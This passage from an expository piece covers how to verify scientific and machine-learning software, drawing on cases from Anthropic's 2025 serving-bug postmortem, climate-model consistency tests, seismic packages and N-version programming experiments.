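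Splitting training across many GPUs can protect the weights from errors. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the final weight gradients did little harm, partly because the training software averages those gradients over all 16 GPUs. Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU, so their gradients weren't averaged this way. Averaging wouldn't help with an infinite value, since the average would be infinite too.

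In some of the runs by Tyagi and colleagues, the loss curve looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy model. These models did slightly worse on separate language tests. Ma and colleagues showed that two healthy runs can also differ, so faulty hardware may not explain all of the difference. Still, a normal loss curve is weak evidence that the hardware worked.

### When every machine makes the same mistake

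Replay compares one GPU with another, so it can't detect an error that they share. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which presents a system for testing processors, distinguishes electrical defects, which affect one or a few chips, from logic bugs, which affect every chip of a design. A compiler error is like a logic bug because every machine runs the same wrong instructions, so all the hashes match.

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes such an error in the compiler of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks. Because of the error, training of the language model OLMo failed to converge on a good model. In an earlier study of 575 bugs in compilers for neural networks, 151 could make a program give wrong output.

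In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why some users of its Claude language models had been getting worse answers. It described three overlapping faults, none of which was in the models' weights.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, and those servers gave worse answers. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

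The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, it occasionally caused the servers to give a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not report what share of requests this fault or the third affected.

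The third fault was in the compiler for the TPUs, and it affected how the program picked the next token. A language model gives every possible token a probability, and the program then chooses at random among the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most likely token. The compiler used 32-bit numbers for some operations and 16-bit numbers for others. Suppose one part of a program calculates the highest probability as 0.4010, and another part keeps only tokens that reach this figure. If the second part uses 16-bit numbers, it rounds 0.4010 to 0.4004 and discards the most likely token. The real program was more complicated but had the same kind of mismatch.

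The engineers first added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second compiler bug. This bug affected an approximate method that the program used to find the most likely tokens quickly. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for some batch sizes and models it returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to two other models.

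The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which pointed to the compiler. Such a comparison must allow for harmless rounding differences between machines, but a missing top token is far too large an error to be one. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which by that time added little overhead.

Anthropic ran evaluations throughout, but they missed all three faults. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not spoil the final answer. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause.

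The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, but only 70% when they are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the drop would be only 1.6 points. To distinguish the smaller drop from chance, Anthropic would have needed to send about a million questions through the same router as its customers' requests. It has since said it will run its evaluations continuously on the live system.

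## Testing outputs against known answers and normal variation

A person can work out by hand how warm the cup of coffee should be after an hour, so a wrong program is easy to catch. But people run large models because they can't get the answer any other way. Computer scientists call a source of right answers a test oracle. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that many programs have none, either because they exist to find an unknown answer or because checking their output would take too much work. Testers of such programs have to find inputs whose answers they do know, or check the output for properties that every right answer must have.

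### Choosing the answer first

Some equations have exact solutions in simple cases. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) gives the example of a fluid between two parallel plates, one of which is moving. The fluid's speed rises evenly from one plate to the other. The friction term in the equations depends on how sharply the speed profile bends, so it is zero everywhere when the profile is a straight line. A program that computes friction with the wrong sign could still match the exact solution. Exact solutions often leave terms untested in this way, because they exist only where the equations become unusually simple.

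In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester gets a known answer by choosing one first and then changing the equation so that the answer is correct.

Suppose the coffee's excess temperature T falls at a rate of T + T²/100 degrees per hour, where the second term is a crude allowance for evaporation. (This equation has an exact solution, but the method also works for equations that don't.) The tester chooses T = 20 + 10 sin t as the answer, with t in hours. At the start, T is 20 and has to rise by 10 degrees per hour, but the equation alone would make it fall by 24. So the tester adds an imaginary heater that supplies 34 degrees per hour at the start. Its general formula is 10 cos t + T + T²/100, with T taken from the chosen curve. With the heater, that curve is the exact solution, and T after one hour is 28.41.

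The tester then runs the program with two time steps. The last column of this table is for a program in which someone has typed 1,000 instead of 100 in the evaporation term:

| Time step | Error of the correct program (degrees) | Error of the faulty program (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.38 | 4.04 |
| 7.5 minutes | 0.19 | 3.81 |

Halving the time step halves the correct program's error, as it should with this scheme. The faulty program converges to a value about 3.6 degrees too high as the step shrinks.

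The heater doesn't need to make physical sense, because verification only concerns whether the program solves its equations. Roy recommends smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, chosen so that every term in the equations matters and none is much larger than the others. The functions should also stay within the limits the program relies on. For example, if the program takes the square root of the temperature, the chosen temperature must not be negative.

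In *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Roy, Nelson and colleagues (2004) tested two programs that simulate gas flow. The US Department of Energy was developing one, Premo, for its nuclear stockpile programme, and NASA, Boeing and an Air Force test centre maintained the other, Wind. For the tests with friction, they made the gas unrealistically viscous so that friction would matter as much as the flow itself. They ran the friction-free tests on five grids, from 9 × 9 points to 129 × 129. Each time the spacing halved, the errors of both programs fell by a factor of about four, as theory predicted.

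### The order of accuracy

That factor of four means the programs are second-order accurate. Halving the spacing divides the error of a scheme of order p by 2ᵖ, provided the grid is already fine enough. The coffee program is first-order, so its error only halves.

A tester can also estimate the order without knowing the exact answer, by running the program on three grids. Suppose the results are 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01, and each grid has half the spacing of the one before. The result changes by 0.12 and then by 0.03, so the observed order is

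p = log₂(0.12 / 0.03) = log₂ 4 = 2

If the error keeps shrinking by a factor of four, the remaining error is a third of the last change, because 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on add up to 1/3. The estimate of the exact answer is therefore 1.01 − 0.03/3 = 1.00. This is called Richardson extrapolation. Roy notes that Richardson used it to find the stresses in a masonry dam from two solutions calculated by hand.

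The estimated size of the error depends on the order. Roy shows that a 5% difference between the results on two grids can mean an error of 0.7% with a third-order scheme and a halved spacing, or about 9% with a first-order scheme and a spacing reduced by only a third. People sometimes report the difference itself as the error. An estimate that accounts for the order is better, but it is as likely to be too small as too large, so engineers multiply it by a safety factor, usually 3 for two grids, or 1.25 for three grids if the observed order matches the expected one.

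A wrong order is a sign of a problem even if the results converge on the right answer. Suppose a program that should be second-order gives 1.08, 1.04 and 1.02. The changes are 0.04 and 0.02, so the order is 1. The results still approach 1.00, so someone who checked only for convergence would miss the problem. Some part of the program, perhaps a formula at the edge of the grid, is less accurate than its designers intended.

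The cause may not be a mistake in the code. The grids may be too coarse for the formula to apply, or the true solution may contain a sudden jump, such as a shock wave. Rounding or stopping an iterative calculation too early can also distort the measurement. Roy advises keeping both of these errors at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error.

### Mistakes with the right order

Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, say that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Their blind tests showed that it misses some mistakes. A mistake that slows the program down without changing its answer will pass, as will a mistake in an option that the test never switches on.

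Some mistakes make the answer worse but still pass the test. Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan (2019) point out in *Rigorous Code Verification* that the test misses bugs whose errors shrink at the same rate as the scheme's own. The original coffee program with the missing step is an example, since it converged at the expected rate.

Their remedy is to calculate from theory how large the error on a particular grid should be and compare it with the actual error. For the coffee, the scheme should be about 1.10 degrees too low with ten steps and 0.11 too low with a hundred. The correct program is too low by 1.15 and 0.11, but the faulty one is too high by nearly the predicted amounts, so this check exposes it immediately. The check takes more mathematics than measuring the order, which may be why the simpler test is more common.

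Without a known answer, measuring the order is a weaker test still, and the faulty program for the steel rod would pass it.

Roy and colleagues think that a set of options needs verifying only once if the job is done properly, which assumes that nobody changes the code afterwards. Others see verification as a gradual accumulation of evidence. The method requires programmers to add the imaginary heater, or its equivalent, to the program and to derive a new one for each option that alters the equations. This is manageable for a flow solver but a lot of work for a climate model with hundreds of thousands of lines of cloud formulas and kludges, many of which switch on and off abruptly.

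### Conservation laws and metamorphic tests

Even if nobody knows the correct answer, it may have to obey a known law. For example, the total amount of water in a closed system must stay constant. The heat balance that exposed the faulty rod program is another such law, as is equipartition, which revealed the error in the Berkeley water simulations. These checks take little computation, and a program can perform them during every run. But many wrong answers also obey the law, as happened when the air and water kept swapping temperatures.

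In metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues named in 1998, the tester runs a program at least twice with different inputs and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, if coffee cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's, doubling the initial difference should double the difference at every later time. A program that mistakenly multiplies the difference by 0.9 nine times instead of ten still passes this test, because its output also doubles.

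The faulty program fails a different test. Cooling the coffee for two hours should give the same result as cooling it for one hour, then restarting from that result for another hour. The correct program multiplies by 0.9 twenty times either way, so 60 degrees becomes 7.29. The faulty one leaves out one step per run, so it gives 8.11 degrees for a single two-hour run and 9.01 for two one-hour runs. Because these results differ, the tester can see that something is wrong without knowing that the right answer is 7.29.

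It is hard to think of a relation that the bug violates. For example, a program that always printed zero would pass both tests. In a chaotic model, two runs that should agree will also differ anyway because their rounding errors grow.

### Comparing one climate with another

If a programmer reorders some sums in the climate model CESM, or moves it to another computer, the output is no longer bit-for-bit identical, and after a few simulated weeks the weather is completely different. The programmer then has to determine whether rounding alone caused the difference.

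According to Baker and colleagues, developers used to run the model on the new machine for typically 400 simulated years. They compared the results with those from a trusted machine and gave everything to a senior climate scientist for approval. The procedure was slow and expensive, and it depended largely on that scientist's judgement.

Baker and colleagues replaced it with a statistical test. They first ran the trusted version 151 times for one simulated year each, changing only the starting temperatures, by about one part in 10¹⁴. The runs soon had different weather but, as far as anyone could tell, the same climate. They form an ensemble that shows how much the model's output normally varies.

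For each run, the software averages every atmospheric variable over the year and the globe. The model output 134 variables by default, of which 14 were redundant or never varied, leaving 120. Many of the 120 averages rise and fall together, so if each average from a new run were checked separately against its normal range, a single oddity could show up in dozens of them. Separate checks can also miss an odd combination. Price-Broncucia and colleagues give the example of heavy rain and no clouds, each of which might be normal by itself.

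The test therefore uses principal component analysis. This replaces the 120 variables with 120 weighted sums of them, called principal components, and chooses the weights so that the components don't correlate with one another across the ensemble. The analysis needs more runs than variables, which is one reason the ensemble has 151 runs. The first component accounts for about 21% of the variation and the second for 17%. The test keeps the first 50 components, more than is usual, because an error may appear in one that normally varies very little.

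To test a new machine or a change to the code, a user makes three one-year runs. The software calculates the 50 components for each run and flags any that lie more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's average. The new machine or code fails if at least three components are each flagged in at least two of the three runs.

This rule looks fussy, but a simpler one would raise constant false alarms. A normally distributed quantity lies more than two standard deviations from its average 4.55% of the time, so even a perfectly good run should have two or three flags among its 50 components. The chance that a particular component gets a flag in at least two runs out of three is

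3 × 0.0455² × 0.9545 + 0.0455³ ≈ 0.006

The chance that this happens to three or more of the 50 is about 0.35%. That calculation assumes that the distributions are perfectly normal and their widths are known exactly. In practice, Baker and colleagues used simulation to choose the rule so that it would wrongly flag 0.5% of good versions, or one in 200.

### What the yearly test caught

Baker and colleagues tried the test on changes whose effects they thought they knew. Five harmless changes, such as using a different compiler or switching off optimization, all passed. They then altered 11 settings that climate scientists expected to affect the climate. Ten of these changes failed, most by a wide margin, with between 9 and 45 components over the limit.

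The exception was a setting that controls how strongly the model smooths out small-scale motion. It mainly affects extremes, such as very heavy rain, which largely disappear in a global annual average.

The test also found errors that nobody had planted. One supercomputer, Mira, decisively failed an early version of the test, while all the others passed. Investigators found that the atmosphere's energy didn't balance, and eventually traced the problem to a mistake in the code that generates clouds. The mistake affected only computers that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from most, and Mira was the only such machine in the group.

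On another occasion, developers replaced the sea-ice program with a new version that was not supposed to change the simulated climate. At most one component was over the limit with the old version, but 19 or 20 were with the new one. The developers found several errors, and settings that needed adjusting, in the mode used for atmospheric experiments. They had missed these problems when they tested the ice program by itself.

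One compiler version, combined with aggressive optimization, put 38 components over the limit. Baker and colleagues stopped using that compiler because this was quicker than looking for the cause.

Three of nine supported machines failed narrowly, with four or five components over the limit. When the team repeated the test seven more times on two of them, some repeats passed and others failed, so a single pass or fail near the limit is weak evidence by itself. In 2015 nobody could tell whether these machines had a fault or the ensemble was too narrow. Researchers later traced Mira's failures to the fused multiply-add instruction.

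### Nine time steps

Even a one-year run takes a couple of hours on a large computer. In 2018, Milroy, Baker and colleagues cut the run to four and a half simulated hours in *Nine time steps*. Many people had assumed that such a short test couldn't work, because the model amplifies rounding differences so quickly at the start. In two runs that began almost identically, nearly all the variables agreed in only a few digits by about the tenth step. But the spread among a larger group of runs was still modest at the ninth step, so the team could tell what was normal.

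The short test uses an ensemble of 350 runs, each requiring about a seventieth as much computation as a one-year run. It uses the values at the ninth step instead of averages over a year, so it is more sensitive to small local changes. To measure this sensitivity, Milroy and colleagues made 30 runs of each altered version and counted how many of the 4,060 possible sets of three runs would fail the test.

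One of their changes made bare glacier ice perfectly black. This affected only 0.36% of the grid cells, and they expected it to pass both tests. It failed the short test 96.3% of the time and the yearly test 12.8% of the time. The smoothing setting that had been missed in 2015 failed the yearly test only a third of the time, but it failed the short test far more often.

The short test is so sensitive that it also rejects changes that don't matter in the long run. It rejected a replacement random-number generator in the radiation code and a different method for stepping the winds forward in time, though both changes passed the yearly test.

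The short test could miss errors that take time to develop, but Milroy and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to produce such an error. None of the changes that scientists and engineers suggested did so, so the team contrived two. In one, they stopped all land and sea north of 57°N from reflecting sunlight. The runs begin on 1 January, when that region gets almost no sunlight. In the other, they altered the drainage of deep soil, which takes months to affect the air.

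They advise using the short test first and the yearly one only if the short one fails. If the yearly test then passes, someone has to decide whether the change is trivial or will take longer than a year to show its effects. The method therefore still needs expert judgement, but in fewer cases.

### Other models and an off-by-one error

Price-Broncucia and colleagues worked out how to set up the short test for other models. The runs must be long enough for the initial disturbance to reach most of the variables. To check this, they count at each step how many variables fail a test for a normal distribution, and they end the runs where the count levels off.

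The ensemble also has to be large enough. If it is too small, the software overestimates how much the first components vary and misses real errors in them. It also underestimates how much the later components vary and raises false alarms there, and the two faults don't cancel out.

| | Atmosphere of CESM 2.3 | MPAS-A, another atmospheric model |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 275 | 43 |
| Time steps | 7 | 12 |
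| Components kept | 130 | 26 |
| Runs in the ensemble | 1,800 | 200 |
| Limit, in standard deviations | 2.24 | 2 |

CESM needs the wider limit because about 4% of good versions would fail by chance with 130 components and a limit of two standard deviations.

They then tested a realistic programming mistake in MPAS-A. The model's code sets a minimum viscosity, or stickiness, for the air in the top three layers. From the lowest of these layers to the highest, the minimum is one third, two thirds and all of a fixed value. A programmer rewriting this code to handle any number of layers might miscount by one, which would change the minimums to zero, one third and two thirds of that value.

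Comparing the outputs directly doesn't reveal the mistake. After six simulated hours, the horizontal winds in a correct rewrite differed from the original by 0.12430 metres per second on average (the root mean square), and those in the faulty rewrite by 0.12436. Chaos had made the harmless rounding differences as large as the effect of the bug. Yet the consistency test failed the correct rewrite only 0.22% of the time and the faulty one 100% of the time. The test works because it checks how global averages vary together over many runs, and rounding doesn't change that pattern.

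The averaging hid real changes in an ocean model, so CESM's ocean test compares each grid point separately. The test also can't yet handle a switch from double to single precision. Single precision can't store a disturbance as small as one part in 10¹⁴, so the runs would all start out the same.

### An error in the baseline

The consistency test compares a new version with a trusted one. If the trusted version contains a bug, all the runs in the ensemble contain it too, so a new version with the same bug passes and a version with the bug fixed may well fail.

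On a new supercomputer, MPAS-A failed the test 88% of the time with the fused multiply-add instruction switched on and 0.1% of the time with it off. The instruction rounds less often, so in theory it should make the results more accurate. Price-Broncucia and colleagues say the test can't show which of two versions is correct.

Baker and colleagues also accept that they can never be certain of their baseline. Their confidence in it comes partly from the experience of CESM's scientists, which the old 400-year procedure relied on too. The baseline also changes, because developers create a new ensemble whenever they make a change that they know will alter the model's climate. In 2015 this happened several times a year. A bug introduced with such a change becomes part of the new baseline, and only other kinds of test, such as manufactured solutions and conservation laws, might find it.

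### Why a language model's answers vary

Setting a language model's temperature to zero turns off the random choice of tokens, so the program always takes the most likely one. The same prompt should then always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

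A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt because a server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control. With a different batch size, the GPU may divide a long sum into different pieces, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can be enough to change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then be different. People often blame the unpredictable order in which the parts of a GPU finish their work, but Horace He and colleagues found that this is usually not the reason during inference, because the programs involved give identical results if they receive an identical batch of requests.

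He and colleagues rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the rewritten operations were slower. In a trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Identical answers are easier to check, but they aren't necessarily right. A server with the wrong weights can be perfectly consistent.

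### Telling noise from a different model

Companies that run open models for customers sometimes compress them to save money, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The companies can also make mistakes. A customer who gets an unexpected answer can't tell from that answer alone whether the model has changed.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use an approach much like Baker and colleagues' climate test. They collect answers from the company's service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test statistically whether both sets could come from the same distribution. With an average of only ten answers per prompt, their best test typically detected an alteration about 77% of the time. When they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. As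 with the climate test, a difference isn't proof of a fault, and some of these 11 services may have been just as useful to their customers.

Checkers can learn much more from each answer if they know which random numbers the service used. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the program picks the first if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. Rounding might change the 60% to 59.99%, which changes the choice only if the random number falls between 0.5999 and 0.6, or once in 10,000 draws on average. If compression changes the probability to 57%, the choice changes in three draws out of 100. Over 300 such tokens, a checker would expect about nine mismatches from the compressed model and almost certainly none from rounding.

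Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *DiFR*. The checker recomputes the scores on a trusted copy of the model, using the same random numbers, and measures how far each token in the answer is from the one the copy would have picked. A near-tie counts for much less than a large gap. With 300 tokens, the method separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. It also detected simulated bugs and mistakes in how the program picked tokens.

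The checker needs the weights and a second run of the model, so customers of a company that keeps its weights secret can't use the method themselves. If one team controls both runs, it can make them bit-for-bit identical, as ByteDance does for replay. Cryptographic proofs of inference would remove the need for a second run. The comparison also depends on the trusted copy and, like replay, misses any compiler error that both runs share.

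## Comparing independently built programs and models

Someone who writes a second program from scratch may avoid a mistake in the first, or make a different one, and then the two outputs will differ. Comparing a program with a trusted copy of itself can't reveal a mistake that both copies contain.

A disagreement between two programs shows that at least one has a bug only if both were written to the same specification. Suppose two programmers both receive the recipe for the cooling coffee, which is to multiply 60 degrees by 0.9 ten times. One program gives 20.92 and the other 23.25, so at least one of them has a bug. A third programmer adds a term for evaporation and gets less than 20.92. That difference doesn't reveal a bug, because the third programmer was modelling the coffee differently. Comparing different models of one target tests their assumptions as well as their code, and it can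 be hard to tell which of the two has failed.

### Nine seismic packages

Scientists seldom write a second program for the same job, because borrowing a colleague's is easier. The oil industry was an exception. Rival companies processed the echoes from seismic surveys with software they kept secret from one another, although many of the mathematical methods were public. By the early 1990s, about 15 large Fortran packages did much the same job.

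Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared nine software packages in a four-year experiment. According to Hatton, each package had around 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment probably used 150,000. A 46-page document fixed the order of the processing and every setting a user could choose. All nine packages received the same survey data and put it through 14 published algorithms, each of which worked on the output of the one before. Hatton and Roberts compared the packages' data at 14 points in the sequence.

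Just after reading the data from tape, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, about as well as single precision allows, apart from subtle errors in two of them. They differed by around 8% by the fourth comparison point, and by 30% to 100% between the sixth and the tenth, where the computation is heaviest. A step that compresses the data then reduced the difference to about 20%. At the last point, where geologists begin to interpret the result, the difference was around 100% again, and agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one.

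Geologists need accuracy to about three significant figures to place a well. Experienced geologists who looked at the nine final pictures saw different but equally legitimate arrangements of rock, and Hatton warns that such differences could put a $20 million well in the wrong place.

Rounding can't explain much of this. In an earlier test, one package's results had agreed to four figures on different computers with different compilers. Data from different packages were also often misaligned by one or two time samples, an obvious mistake that happens when a programmer starts counting an array from the wrong place. Hatton and Roberts removed these shifts before calculating the differences, so the percentages above don't include them.

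The best evidence that the other differences came from bugs is that each time Hatton and Roberts reported one to a package's developers, the developers found a fault, and correcting the fault made the difference disappear. This happened several times, with different packages. Hatton later wrote that some of these faults had survived many years of running, and that each repair brought the packages closer together. But nobody could tell whether they were converging on the right answer, because nobody knew what it was. Even drilling a well doesn't settle the matter, because drilling disturbs the rock.

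No single package caused the disagreement. One did badly throughout, but others were furthest from the rest at different stages. The disagreement also followed the patterns in the data instead of looking like noise, so a geologist could mistake it for real structure. Wilson (2021), in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, takes this to mean that programmers working on different packages make similar mistakes. That may well be true, but this comparison is poorly suited to showing it, because a mistake that all nine packages shared would have caused no disagreement.

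The experiment also included 20 proprietary algorithms, which did the same physical job in each package but followed no common published formula. The packages disagreed two to seven times as much on these. Some of that extra disagreement must come from the designers' different choices, which are not bugs. Wilson describes a similar mixture in a 2019 comparison of programs that process sonar echoes from the seabed, which traced some differences to assumptions about the science and others to ways of doing the calculation. The programs already differed considerably after the first stage, which was reading the raw data.

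### Materials codes that came to agree

Physicists who calculate the properties of solids have had much better results. They mostly use density-functional theory to calculate a material's energy from the density of its electrons instead of following each electron separately. The theory needs an approximate formula for part of the energy. Many groups use the same one, called PBE after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof.

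Lejaeghere and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 15 programs, with 40 ways of representing the atoms and electrons, on crystals of 71 elements. Each program calculated a crystal's energy per atom at several volumes, with the crystal slightly compressed or stretched. The resulting curve is lowest at the crystal's natural volume. To compare two programs, the team shifted their curves so that the lowest energies matched, then measured the typical gap between the curves over volumes within 6% of the natural one.

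Recent methods typically differed by about 1 millielectronvolt per atom, compared with a thermal energy kT of about 25 millielectronvolts at room temperature. The programs differed from one another about as much as high-precision experiments do. Older methods agreed less well.

Bosoni and colleagues then extended the test to compounds in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations via reproducible and universal workflows* (preprint 2023, journal version 2024). For each of the first 96 elements, they used four crystals of the pure element and six oxides, 960 crystals in all. Two programs that calculate every electron supplied the reference curves. The team used these curves to check and improve nine methods that save time by replacing the inner electrons with a simpler approximation.

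These programs agreed much better than the seismic packages, partly because their task is easier to specify. Each program solves one well-defined problem for a small, regular crystal, and its user can refine the numerical settings until the curve stops changing. The seismic data passed through 14 algorithms, so an early error affected everything after it.

The more important reason is probably that the physicists could see one another's results. A developer whose program gave an odd curve for iron could find out and look for the cause. The seismic companies couldn't compare their results until Hatton and Roberts made it possible, and then their packages began to converge too.

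This makes the physicists' agreement slightly weaker evidence, because if developers adjust a method until it matches a reference, the match no longer confirms the reference. To confirm the reference, Bosoni and colleagues relied on the agreement between the two programs that calculate every electron. Agreement between programs also cannot show that PBE is right. PBE makes most crystals slightly too large, and every correct program that uses it reproduces this error.

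### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Agreement would be very strong evidence if separate programs failed independently. Two programs that are each wrong on one input in 1,000 would then both be wrong on only one in a million. Engineers relied on this idea in N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program for the same task and the system uses the majority result. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Railway signals in Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing two programs on huge numbers of inputs and treating every agreement as a correct answer, which would make each program a test oracle for the other.

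Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could use any reference book but couldn't discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

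Twenty-seven programs passed, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million random inputs, comparing their output with that of another program that had already been through several million tests. Each input required 241 yes-or-no results, and any wrong result counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the least reliable was right more than 99% of the time.

But the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, including two on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 tests with multiple failures. The excess is roughly 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

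Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times. Four of the 27 programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. That works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine of a small angle is so close to 1 that, with few digits, the cosines of two different small angles can round to the same number. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 180 degrees or an angle of zero, but not both. One program failed 231 times for this reason, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first one failed too.

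Knight and Leveson attributed the shared failures to the difficulty of the problem rather than to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to reduce such failures.

The experiment has limits. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, most of the students had little work experience, and everyone solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations that assume versions fail independently can make N-version programming look much more reliable than it is, not that the method never works.

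### Why separate programmers fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how failures could be related even though the students worked separately. They considered all the programmers who might have taken the job. For each input x, let q(x) be the proportion whose program would fail on x. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so q varies.

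Now choose two programmers at random, neither of whom influences the other. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability q(x), so both fail with probability q(x)². To find how often this happens in use, average q² over the inputs that the programs will receive. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

probability that both fail = mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

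If failures were independent, the figure would be only (mean of q)². The true figure is never lower, because the variance can't be negative, and it equals (mean of q)² only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that q, the fraction of programmers who would get a given input wrong, is 0.5 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest. The mean of q is then 0.005, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.005², or 0.000025. But both fail a quarter of the time on the hard 1%, so the actual probability is 0.0025, a hundred times as high. If one program fails, the input must be hard, which raises the chance that the other fails from 0.5% to 50%.

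The next table keeps the average failure rate at 5,000 per million inputs and changes only how the difficulty is spread:

| Which programs fail | Two programs both fail, per million inputs | A majority of three fails, per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of them, on every input | 25 | 75 |
| 10% of them, on one input in 20 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 50% of them, on one input in 100 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| All of them, on one input in 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

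In the third row, voting among three programs is no better than using one. If 60% of programmers would write a program that fails on the hard inputs, voting is worse, because the failing programs usually outvote the others. A single program would fail 6,000 times per million, and a majority of three would fail 6,480 times.

The situation can be better than this in two ways. First, programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong answers, so comparing them still shows that something is wrong. This helps when the output is a temperature or a pressure, but not when it is a single yes-or-no answer, which can be wrong in only one way. Second, the programmers could come from groups that find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that the covariance between the two groups' difficulties then replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative, so two programs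 could in principle fail together less often than independence predicts.

Changing the programming language or the programmer doesn't seem to be enough to make errors independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI systems that write software. They used three programming languages and 23 models from several companies, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Of these, 27 made no errors in a million tests. The other 21 had shared failures on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

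Most of the trouble came from one piece of geometry. Under the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which form a very flat triangle, that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents.

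Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. So voting mainly protected against that one program. It didn't protect against the circle mistake, because two programs that made it would outvote a third that didn't.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability the most demanding uses require, experiments can't justify the assumption that programs fail independently. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together on less than one input in a billion, a tester would have to run about three billion inputs without a joint failure. Testing a single program to the same standard would take just as many inputs, so the second program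 saves no testing.

Disagreement is therefore much more informative than agreement. When the two groups simulating supercooled water got different results from the same model, at least one program had to be wrong. If both programs had made the same error of swapping velocities between molecules, their results would have agreed.

### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate modellers have compared their models since 1989. The models have different specifications, so a difference in their results may reflect a bug, a coarser grid or a different assumption about how clouds form. Many of the models also share code. For example, the Norwegian climate model started from CESM but uses a different ocean program, and Australia's model contains the British Met Office's atmosphere program.

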